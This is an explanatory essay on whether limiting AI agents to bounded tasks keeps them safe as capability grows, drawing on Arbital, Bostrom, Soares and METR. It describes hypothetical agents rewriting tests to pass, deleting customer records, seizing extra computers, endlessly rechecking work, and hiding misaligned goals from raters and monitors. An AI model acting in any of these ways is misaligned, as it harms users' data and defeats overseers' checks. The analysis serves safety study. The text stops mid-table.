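# Bounded tasks and open-ended goals: does the safety of delegating to AI hold as capability grows?

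## What separates a bounded task from an open-ended goal?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can run commands, send messages and work through many steps without help. A person might ask one to "fix this bug by noon" or "make this company as profitable as possible." Fixing the bug is a bounded task because the agent can complete it within a limited region, time and amount of effort, after which further effort adds nothing. Profit is an open-ended goal. More time, resources or effort can always advance it further, so the goal itself never gives the agent a reason to stop.

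Whether it is safe to delegate only tasks that finish to a capable AI depends on what exactly the limit applies to, and probably also on how capable the system is. Many people suppose that such delegation is safe, since a system that fixes a bug and then does nothing seems harmless. Researchers can test today's agents, but nobody has observed an AI far beyond human ability, so claims about one rest on theory and extrapolation.

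Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend), gives a stricter definition in its entry *Task (AI goal)*. A task is a goal or subgoal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. A goal must meet all three conditions to count as a task. "Make as many paperclips as possible" meets none of them. "Make as much profit as possible by Friday" has a deadline, but it isn't a task because more effort before Friday keeps yielding more profit. "Keep this room at 20 degrees" is confined to one room and takes little effort at any moment, but it isn't a task because it never ends.

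A bounded task can be very large. A companion entry, Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, uses curing cancer as an example of a task, and that could take more resources than most companies own. A bounded task can also be done without supervision. A reader commenting under the definition complains that the phrase "task AI" suggests a system without autonomy, when the agent it describes may work entirely alone until the job is done.

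### How an agent chooses a plan

In decision theory, the standard way to score plans is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent values a bug fixed by noon at 1 and an unfixed bug at 0, and is considering three plans (the numbers are invented). It could write a patch and test it once, with a 96% chance of success, for an expected utility of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.96. It could spend the rest of the morning re-testing, for 0.99. Or it could seize forty of the company's other computers and test the patch under every condition it can think of, for 0.995.

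A maximiser, an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, takes the forty computers because they raise the chance of success by half a percentage point, and no gain is too small to count. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility passes a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, as in Arbital's example, one round of testing is enough. But the forty computers also pass the threshold, and the rule doesn't favour the plan that uses fewer resources.

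An agent can keep working on a bounded goal after it appears to have been met. In Arbital's example, the enchanted broom of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* keeps pouring water into a cauldron that already looks full. An agent can also pursue an open-ended goal only up to a limit. For example, a satisficer could settle for an expected profit of £1 million, although profit has no ceiling.

### Four places for a bound

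A goal can therefore have a limit that the agent's rule for choosing actions lacks. Limits can also be in the wording of the instruction or in the agent's permissions, and these need to be distinguished from limits in the goal or the rule.

| Where the bound sits | With a bound | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | "Fix this bug by noon" | "Make this software as reliable as you can" |
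| Goal the AI in fact acts on | The bug is gone at noon | Every test passes, for as long as possible |
| Rule by which it chooses | Accept any plan with a 95% chance of success | Take the plan with the highest chance |
| Permissions it holds | One folder of code, until noon | The company's whole network, with no expiry |

A developer might ask an agent to "fix this bug by noon", where the bug shows up as a failed automated test. The request is bounded, but the agent's goal comes from its earlier training, which may have rewarded it for passing tests. If the goal it acts on is "every test passes, for as long as possible", it has reason to keep watching the code after noon and to undo any change by a colleague that might break the test again.

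Now suppose training went well and the goal matches the words. If the agent is a maximiser, it still takes the forty computers. If it is instead a satisficer with a password to the customer database, the first plan it finds that clears the threshold might be to delete the customer records that trigger the bug. That plan is quick, takes little effort and works by noon, but customers lose their data even though three of the four places had a bound.

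Tight permissions alone do not turn an open-ended goal into a bounded one. Confining an agent to one folder is valuable because the agent can do little outside it, but any gap in the restrictions is still useful to an agent pursuing an open-ended goal. Permissions also differ from scope, which is the set of systems, resources and actions that people have authorised the agent to use for a task. For example, a password left in a configuration file may let the agent open a database that no one authorised it to use.

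By one account, the gap between wording and goal already shows in ordinary use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi reviews GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. He finds that it can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted. He also finds it good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly, which he says leads to frequent "mission creep". This is a commentator's impression, and he cannot see the model's goals any better than its users can. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if training had instilled a goal slightly different from the instruction.

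The table leaves out a case described on Arbital, in which one of the many processes below an AI's main goal is open-ended while everything above it is bounded. An example is a routine that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible". Arbital's entry therefore treats a bounded goal as a start on building a safe system but does not call it sufficient.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

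Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts powerful AI systems by how they would work for people. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes his types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, pursuing objectives that may reach far into the future. A tool, like most ordinary software, has no goals directing it.

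Arbital explicitly calls an AI built to carry out bounded tasks a genie. A commenter on the entry explains that people decide which short-term jobs will add up to something good in the long run and the genie does them, whereas a sovereign also chooses the jobs itself.

Bostrom was reluctant to treat the types as a ranking by safety, though they look like one. According to the summary, he thought the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one and that each type could more or less emulate the others. For example, a coding agent that fixes one bug and waits is a genie, but the same model with a standing order to keep the code healthy is close to being a sovereign, even though its job is dull. By the summary's account, an AI that works in an office and never takes over the world would also count as a sovereign.

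An oracle is bounded mainly in its permissions, because it can only answer questions. *Superintelligence 15* quotes an old reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, to people who suppose that a question-answerer needs no goals. He argues that it needs them to decide how to think, including which knowledge to acquire, how to distil it, and which answer to choose. People miss this because answering "7:30" when someone asks the time does not feel like pursuing a goal. The argument is strongest for an oracle that must plan its own research, and much weaker for a pocket calculator, which Bostrom counts as a narrow oracle. According to the study-guide site SuperSummary, Bostrom had a related worry that a tool with a powerful enough internal search might find dangerous solutions or develop agent-like behaviour that nobody planned.

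### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is about as able as a skilled person across most intellectual work, though uneven from one skill to another. Superintelligence is AI far more able than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither term has a sharp boundary, and authors define them differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a lower bar for human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), the performance of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

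Their bar for superintelligence is very high. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that only matched experts in every field would fall between the two bars. They place both bars on a continuum taken from the Legg–Hutter score, an idealised measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. No one can calculate the score for a real system, but it gives "more intelligent" a meaning that does not depend on a threshold.

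Real systems do not advance evenly along this continuum. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are. This matters for delegation because an AI with average judgement about what its user meant could be better than any person at finding holes in a network's defences. The user could not tell from the label "human-level" which of its skills were superhuman. At the far end of the continuum, a superintelligence would still not be omnipotent, and Genewein and colleagues stress that the limits of physics and computation would constrain it.

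Because these edges are blurred, people disagree about whether AI has reached the first region. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that people may one day date AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Astra had just scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of novel puzzle environments, with specialised software around the model. With the neutral version of that software, it scored 62.7%. The benchmark's organisers said that even a saturated score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world.

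As of December 2026, the best systems can finish very long tasks when a computer can check the result, but they do much worse when someone has to judge it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the doubling time stable but calculated that a systematic error in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor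 of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. For work that needs judgement, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's report on the same update, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI.

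Company data widen the gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI released about their own internal use to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates are around nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. Part of the difference from benchmark results comes from whose speed sets the length of a task. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. But Naam finds gaps of 33 and 41 times between the internal figures and horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, so programmer speed cannot explain all of the difference. Benchmarks of this sort mostly measure skill at bounded tasks with a clear finish, and much real work has no such finish.

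The level is also moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) centrally estimates that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. Outsiders can hardly check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who say that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

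Whether bounded tasks stay safe as capability grows depends on two questions. The first is whether a bounded task limits what the AI tries to do. To fix the bug, the developer's agent first had to read the code. Reading it was an instrumental goal, which is a goal an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Most instrumental goals are harmless, but survival and resources are more troubling because they would help with almost anything. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same instrumental goals useful. If the thesis holds for small tasks as well as ambitious ones, even a bug fix could give an agent some reason for power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

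The other question is whether a bounded task limits the effects of what the AI does. The agent that deleted the customer records was only trying to make the repair. An agent with much larger aims might still change only the code in a single folder if it had no way to act outside it.

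## Why would a bounded task be safer at human level, and which reasons weaken as ability grows?

Someone who asks a colleague to fix a bug by noon relies on much more than the deadline. The colleague will probably repair the code in a normal way, knows without being told to preserve the customer records, and can ask if something is unclear. If the repair fails, someone can usually reverse it. An AI of about human ability is like a colleague in many of these respects, and much of the safety that people credit to the small size of the task comes from this likeness. Greater ability weakens some of these protections and strengthens others, even if the task stays the same.

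### Familiar methods

A human-level agent mostly finds the methods that people find. To fix a bug, it reads the code, changes a few lines and runs the tests, and the developer knows from experience how each step can go wrong. Small jobs may also need only limited abilities, according to Arbital's *Limited AGI*. An AI that couldn't attack networks would never consider doing so, and nobody would have to trust it to reject the idea. But *Limited AGI* warns that developers can't easily limit a general system this way, because it doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that they could set to different strengths. A company that uses its most capable model to fix a bug therefore brings all of the model's abilities to the job.

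Nate Soares explained why extra ability could matter even for a modest goal in a talk at Google, when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with long-term AI risk. He expected training to produce systems whose goals closely match the intended ones during training but diverge sharply in some new environments or when the systems have many more options. MIRI published a transcript of the talk.

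Suppose the developer's agent has learned the goal of passing tests rather than producing working software. A weaker version of the agent can find three ways to make a failing test pass (the numbers are invented). All three repair the code, so the agent behaves exactly like one whose goal is working software. A much more capable version finds 300 ways. Some of them rewrite the test or alter the program that reports the results, and these may be the surest ways to get a pass. The task and the goal are the same for both versions. Training could not correct the goal because the weaker version's behavior never revealed the problem.

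Soares's physical example of an unexpected method is a circuit that turned into a radio. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes how Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates many designs and breeds new ones from the best. The program could connect ten transistors in almost any way through a board of electronic switches. The circuit was meant to oscillate at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing. Preliminary experiments that rewarded only real oscillation made no progress, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise.

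Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, and those signals stayed steady throughout the two-millisecond test. Soares's retelling differs slightly. He says the circuit replayed the test device's own signal and ignored a capacitor on the chip, whereas Layzell had set out to do without capacitors.

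The experiment shows that a precise, harmless target can leave the method unrestricted. It is not evidence that strange methods become more common as ability grows, because this algorithm had no understanding of radio. Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because experimenters include only the influences they think are relevant. Tests of an agent on a simplified copy of a company's network have the same limitation, because a method that depends on something missing from the copy won't appear until the agent works on the real network.

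A more capable agent is also better at legitimate methods, and if it can repair the code properly, it has less need of a trick. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it some months later. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. These are Anthropic's assessments of its own product, but they fit the general picture that more capable models do ordinary engineering better. Tricks remain a problem where doing the job honestly is very hard or the trick takes much less effort.

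Developers could try to keep an AI's methods familiar. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes conservative planning, in which an AI prefers plans similar to ones that people have already approved. For example, after seeing some burritos, it would make another by cooking rather than by nanotechnology. A commenter objects that a conservative agent would be at a significant disadvantage against an unrestricted one. That disadvantage would presumably grow as the unrestricted agent found new and better methods.

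### Questions, checks and repairs

A bounded task gives people obvious moments to step in. The agent can ask a question before it starts, and when it finishes, someone can inspect the result and restore the old version if necessary.

Questions help only if the AI notices that there is something to ask. Arbital gives the example of a system that learns to recognise camouflaged tanks from photographs, where every tank was photographed on a sunny day and every empty forest on a cloudy one. A system that sorts the pictures by brightness gets them all right and has no reason to ask whether its user cares about tanks or weather. Greater ability should help, since a more capable system can think of more rules that fit the same examples.

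AI agents already produce so much work that checking it is difficult. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked about six hours for each hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have built tools in response to follow what the agents are doing. Most stretches of work are still short. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the median for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at around 45 seconds per step. But the longest stretches without human intervention (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

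Automated monitors now do most of the checking at Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August 2026 a monitor screened more than a billion agent decisions before the agents could act on them, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. The figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed. At this scale, employees supervise a monitoring system and look at a few of its most urgent cases, rather than checking the work directly as they would a colleague's bug fix.

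Some of this help should improve as AI does. The Decoder reports that Anthropic studied the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. Any checks the company had at the time had missed these bugs, so this is a real gain, though most would still have got through. A reviewer may also share the blind spots of the agent it reviews, especially if both are the same model.

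A company can add reviewers to handle more work, but they help less when nobody understands the method. In a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026, nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Because the result was a number, people could compare the agents with the researchers without following every experiment. When there is a reliable test like this, checking a result can be much easier than producing it.

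The danger is a result that passes the test and is still wrong. A commenter on Arbital describes a case he heard from Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher. Her group had shown a robot how to put a block into a slot and trained it to recognise success. The robot then positioned the block so that it looked in the camera images as if it were in the slot, when it was far away. The researchers apparently fixed this by giving the robot data on its joint positions. Anyone standing next to the robot could have seen the mistake. If a far more able AI designed a drug that worked in a way no pharmacologist understood, people might have no equally simple way to catch a mistake that the test missed.

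Mistakes also become harder to undo. A developer can restore an old version of a file but cannot unsend an email or make leaked data secret again. Soares compares smarter-than-human AI to a space probe, which engineers can repair from Earth only while its antenna, receiver and software for applying repairs all work. An agent may also have started processes that continue after it shuts down. Arbital's entry gives the example of an AI that builds tiny machines to do its task, where an abort button has to stop the machines as well as the AI. This would be a problem even if the AI's goal gave it no reason to avoid shutdown.

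### The strawberry on a plate

One of the main attractions of bounded tasks is that they look far easier to specify than everything people value. A developer can ask an AI to put a strawberry on a plate without having to describe a good future.

Soares said that he could not build a smarter-than-human AI that would do even the small job of putting a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, however large a computer he had. By contrast, a programmer with an unlimited computer could write a perfect chess program by having it search every possible sequence of moves. Soares did not know what program to write for the strawberry. He took this as a sign that researchers were still confused about the problem, not just short of computing power.

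Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* deals with only one part of the difficulty, which is how to convey to an AI that it should bring a real strawberry and not a plastic fake. It leaves aside whether the AI mugs someone to get one. Suppose one user holds up strawberries and other objects in front of a webcam, and a second user presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The concept "strawberries" fits the training data perfectly, but so does "whatever makes the second user press the button." An AI that learned the second concept could do well by studying that user and finding some other way to get the button pressed.

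Avoiding side effects is probably the harder part. In Arbital's version of the problem, the user wants an AI to just paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI must not paint everything else in case some of it is a car, use white paint under pink light, choose a poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or run over people standing in the way. The user doesn't list these exclusions because the word "just" seems to cover them.

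Soares makes the same point by scoring outcomes in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. A simple program for the broom would give 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. The apprentice's own score would include many more terms, such as −10 if the workshop floods and −1,000,000 if someone dies. The missing terms rarely matter if the broom can only carry buckets at walking pace, because few of the plans available to it could kill anyone. They matter more as the broom gains other ways to fill the cauldron. Soares quotes computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general claim that a system whose score depends on only some of the variables it can change will often push the others to extreme values.

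So a small task may need a more detailed specification as the AI becomes more capable. For a very capable AI, a safe description of the strawberry task would have to rule out everything people would object to in any of the ways it could get a strawberry, which covers a large part of human values.

Vanessa Kosoy went further in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). She was answering Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had argued that humanity should use limited task AI to get through the most dangerous period and only later aim for "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Bensinger considered this a far harder target, but Kosoy suspected that it might be easier. In her view, a given agent's utility function, meaning the scores it attaches to outcomes, is a natural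 concept that probably has a fairly short mathematical description. She did not consider "undesirable side effects" a natural concept, because the word "undesirable" covers so much.

Kosoy's proposal would shorten the description without simplifying what it describes. "Whatever is in Anna's will" is a short phrase, even if the will is 40 pages long and nobody knows where she kept it. The AI would still have to work out the details of what people want, and Yudkowsky criticized this step in his reply. He argued that people don't know their own utility function, if they have one, so an AI would have to infer their preferences about unfamiliar options from data collected when AI was less capable and the options were narrower. Nothing would reliably expose a wrong inference, because an AI could fool the people rating it. He considered working out what people want much harder than training an AI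 to accept correction.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Kosoy had a working system that could settle the matter. Even if Yudkowsky is right that human wants are very hard to capture, Kosoy's argument undermines the assumption that a small task is automatically easy to specify. That assumption is fairly safe for an agent that can only edit one folder, but much less safe for one that can do almost anything.

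People rarely write full specifications for human workers either. A commenter on Arbital proposes that an AI should treat "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, and learn from people's judgements that huge side effects are unwelcome, so nobody would need to list them. He considers it an empirical question how hard such things are to learn, and notes that hand-written rules have tended to do worse than learning. The reply is that a system may seem to have learned the idea perfectly because its tests resemble its training, and the error may show only once the system is powerful enough for it to be disastrous.

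### Understanding an instruction and being moved by it

Language models have since made the learning approach look much more practical. A current model can usually infer that a developer who wants a bug fixed by noon also wants to keep the customer records. For an AI of about human ability, inferring such unstated wishes may improve safety more than any limit in the instruction, and this ability should improve with further training.

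Soares anticipated this point in his talk, before such models existed. He separates a system's model of the world, which includes what it knows about people and language, from the objective that determines which outcomes it pursues. Learning what people mean by "harm" improves the system's predictions but does not by itself change its objective. Similarly, a salesperson on commission can understand that a customer wants a cheap phone and still steer them to an expensive one.

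Soares also argues that an agent is less likely to correct errors in its objective than errors in its beliefs. An agent that is wrong about which server holds a file fails at its own goal, so it has a reason to revise the belief. But an agent that has learned to value passed tests above working software loses nothing by its own standard when it deletes the records. False beliefs also tend to limit the damage an agent does, because it works badly on a network it misunderstands, while a slightly wrong goal doesn't make an agent with accurate beliefs any less effective.

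Soares's evidence that training can instil the wrong goal comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, but people came to value things that used to go along with reproduction, such as good food and love, and later invented birth control. Soares expected something similar if developers trained an AI to score well without being able to inspect what it had learned to pursue. The analogy shows that a strong selection process can produce a mind with goals that differ from what was selected for, but it gives little guidance on how often training will do so, because developers can choose their examples, test the result and train again.

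The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this worry is overstated. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that the goals AI systems learn will sometimes carry over badly to new situations, but he points out that many of the known examples come from very simple systems. One agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant and caused deforestation elsewhere. Thorstad thinks such mistakes are much less likely in a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge. He expects broader training to narrow the range of errors, much as experience does for people.

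He also put one of Russell's scenarios to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He asked it to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and replied that its goal was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. Its answer took account of other people's welfare, although the instruction hadn't mentioned it.

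This is good evidence that GPT-4o understood what a person would mean by the request, but weaker evidence about what would guide a model through hours of unsupervised work, because a model with a different goal could give the same answer. Thorstad's own list of the concerns people raise includes the difficulty of detecting misaligned goals, which an AI might hide.

Soares's argument also has a gap, because it treats an objective and a world-model as distinct parts. A language model is one network that both interprets instructions and chooses actions, and its developers train it to do what people ask. Its understanding of a request may therefore shape its behaviour directly. The salesperson example shows that someone can understand what a person wants without being motivated to provide it, but only experiments can show how often this happens in a particular model. Zvi's impression that GPT-6.2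 Astra serves AI graders better than users is weak evidence that it still happens in recent models.

Thorstad and Soares are partly discussing errors of different sizes. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, arguing that no known misgeneralised goal comes close to what this would require. A bug fix can go badly wrong through a much smaller error, such as the AI giving slightly too much weight to passing the tests.

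A more capable agent is less likely to harm someone through an honest misunderstanding, but greater ability doesn't guarantee that it cares about what it has understood. It is also better at working out what its evaluators hope to see, so a reassuring answer from it is weaker evidence than the same answer from a simple system.

### One worker and many copies

A single employee can do only limited harm in a morning, because they work at human speed on one thing at a time and colleagues may notice if something looks odd. An AI agent of equal skill would have similar limits if a company ran only one.

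In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to figures it released in September (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). Suppose a careful worker causes a serious accident once in every 100,000 tasks. This rate is invented, though agents have left their scope on real systems. A person who does ten tasks a day, 250 days a year, would average one accident every 40 years. If 30,000 equally careful agents worked at the same pace, together they would average three accidents a day.

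The accidents might also happen at the same time. Soares describes how NASA has three independent teams write the same software, runs all three versions, and takes a majority vote when they disagree. This works because separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Copies of one model are not independent. If a misleading comment in a shared file tricks one copy into deleting a database, it will probably trick many others that read the file, so a company could go months without an accident and then have hundreds in an hour.

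Copies can also achieve more by sharing what they find. Soares notes that an attacker can chain a dozen software flaws, none of them serious alone. An agent of ordinary skill might find only one, but a group that pooled its discoveries could find them all. The nine Claude agents in Anthropic's research demonstration shared their findings through a common forum, so this kind of cooperation is already possible on a small scale.

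This makes "human-level" a poor guide to the risk from a whole deployment. Anthropic already has as many agents as there are experts in the group that Genewein and colleagues use as their bar for superintelligence. This doesn't mean the agents coordinate or match experts in every area, and Soni reports that none of the measured research and development was fully autonomous. But a company could gain some of the reach of a superintelligence by running many human-level agents together, even if no single agent became much more able.

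Small jobs can also add up to a more capable AI. Each engineering task at Anthropic may finish, but together the tasks help build the next, more capable model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research, although he found it hard to say by how much. He was responding to METR's assessment of the company, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Even so, people who judge a protection adequate for today's agents may soon be relying on it for more capable ones.

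A company directly controls how many copies of a model it runs, unlike the goal the model has learned. It can run fewer copies, use models from different developers to make shared mistakes less likely, or keep agents from accessing one another's work. Each measure reduces the speed or cost advantage that made the agents attractive.

### What is left at higher ability

The protections also support one another. A developer can check a familiar repair faster than a strange one, and can tolerate a missed mistake if only one agent made it and a backup exists. When several protections weaken together, safety depends more on the rest.

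Greater ability mainly helps an AI understand what people mean and use legitimate methods well, but it also makes it harder for people to recognise those methods and catch errors in time. A very capable AI with a small task could therefore be safer than a human-level one if training has given it the right goal. Otherwise, it could be far more dangerous, and people would have fewer ways to find out beforehand.

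| Protection | At human level | What improves with ability | What weakens with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar methods | The agent mostly uses methods that people know | Skill at legitimate methods | The agent finds more methods that nobody foresaw |
| Questions, checks and repairs | People can follow much of the work and reverse many mistakes | Noticing ambiguity; automated review | Work outgrows human attention and understanding; more effects are permanent |
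| Simple specification | The agent can affect few of the things that the instruction leaves out | Filling in unstated wishes | A safe description has to cover more of what people value |
| Acting on the instruction as meant | Models usually grasp the intent | Understanding of intent | A remaining error in the goal does more damage and is harder to detect |
| Limited damage from one worker | One agent has limited speed and reach | Each copy may make fewer honest mistakes | Each copy can do more, and copies that cooperate can do more still; running many copies weakens this protection even at human level |

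## Does a limited goal limit how hard an AI works at it?

Even if training gives an AI exactly the bounded goal its developer intended, the AI might put far more effort into the job than anyone wanted. An agent can never be completely certain that it has finished, so a maximiser has a reason to keep working even when its goal has a clear end.

### One more bucket

In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk transcript published by MIRI, Soares gives a second reason why the sorcerer's apprentice ends up with a flood, besides the terms missing from the broom's score. The score, 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, looks like a bounded goal. No outcome scores more than 1, so the broom earns nothing for filling a second cauldron. The flood would be unsurprising if the broom earned a point for every bucket.

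But the broom chooses actions, not outcomes, and it can't be sure what an action will lead to. It therefore ranks each action *a* by expected utility:

EU(*a*) = P(full | *a*) × 1 + P(empty | *a*) × 0 = P(full | *a*)

Here P(full | *a*) is the probability that the cauldron is full if the broom takes action *a*. With this utility function, maximising expected utility means making a full cauldron as likely as possible.

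That probability never reaches 1. Arbital cites Cromwell's rule, which says never to assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim about the world. The cauldron looks full, but the broom's camera may be broken, or its memory of what it did may be faulty. Soares adds that the cauldron may leak, or that "full" may mean slightly above the brim.

Further evidence reduces such doubts without eliminating them. Suppose the broom puts the odds of a full cauldron at 99 to 1, then makes an observation that is ten times as likely if the cauldron is full as if it isn't. The odds rise to 990 to 1, and a second such observation raises them to 9,900 to 1. Certainty would require infinite odds, which no finite amount of evidence can produce.

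Another bucket would help in a few of the cases where the broom is wrong, such as a slow leak. Pouring it therefore has a slightly higher expected utility than stopping. After that bucket, the broom compares the same two options and again prefers to pour. Arbital describes an endless series of plans, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each of which takes more effort than the one before and scores slightly better:

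EU(π₁) < EU(π₂) < EU(π₃) < … < 1

The broom keeps increasing its effort until it can do no more, and by then it has flooded the workshop. In Arbital's version, the cauldron needs to be only 90% full, but this margin doesn't help because the broom can doubt its camera at any water level.

The broom doesn't need unlimited intelligence to keep adding water. Soares calls its decision rule "sorta-argmax", meaning that it searches for a while and picks an action that scores relatively well, though perhaps not the best. It only has to notice that adding another bucket scores higher than stopping.

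A person would get bored long before the workshop flooded. Soares points out that programmers could build a system that tires but don't have to, and that a system doesn't start to tire just because it gets better at finding high-scoring actions.

### Exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom makes a similar argument about an AI that runs a paperclip factory. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it converts the Earth, and then much of the observable universe, into paperclips. An obvious remedy is to ask for exactly one million. The AI then can't make a few thousand extra in case it has miscounted.

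An AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips can still keep recounting them after it has made them, a problem that could be called over-verification. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of the relevant chapter, quotes Bostrom's argument that a reasonable AI never gives exactly zero probability to having failed, so "counting and recounting the paperclips" has a higher expected utility than halting. The same reasoning applies whatever the number of paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the same chapter, uses ten, and Bostrom used 32 in an earlier paper.

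A recount is valuable because the AI can act on bad news by making a missing paperclip or removing a surplus one. In Bostrom's 32-paperclip passage, the agent takes "corrective action" if a test fails. Counting produces no paperclips, and the AI can't expect a recount to make it more confident on average, because possible bad news balances possible good news. If nothing could be corrected any more, a maximiser that valued only the paperclips would gain nothing by checking.

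Over-verification can also occur in purely computational tasks. In *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum discussion of Bostrom's passage, one commenter observes that an AI asked for pi to ten decimal places could also use vast resources to check its answer, since its reasoning might contain a slip. Another expects that after a few photographs of the paperclips, the AI's main uncertainty would be whether they are what the user meant, and that a reasonably built AI would ask. A third accepts this but replies that an AI seeking the greatest possible confidence would ask and then keep checking in other ways, because the user's answer leaves some doubt too.

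### What if checking has a cost?

The argument in Bostrom's 32-paperclip passage depends on extra effort having no relevant downside for the agent. One commenter in the forum discussion proposes changing that by penalizing the AI for the resources it uses, including those used by any agents it sets to work.

Even a tiny penalty makes a large difference. Suppose the AI has made its million paperclips and puts the chance of a mistake at 0.01 (all the numbers in this example are invented). Each check has a 90% chance of finding and fixing any remaining mistake, so it cuts the chance of a mistake about tenfold. Success is worth 1.

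| Check | Doubt afterwards | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 |
| 6 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000009 |
| 7 | 0.000000001 | 0.000000009 |

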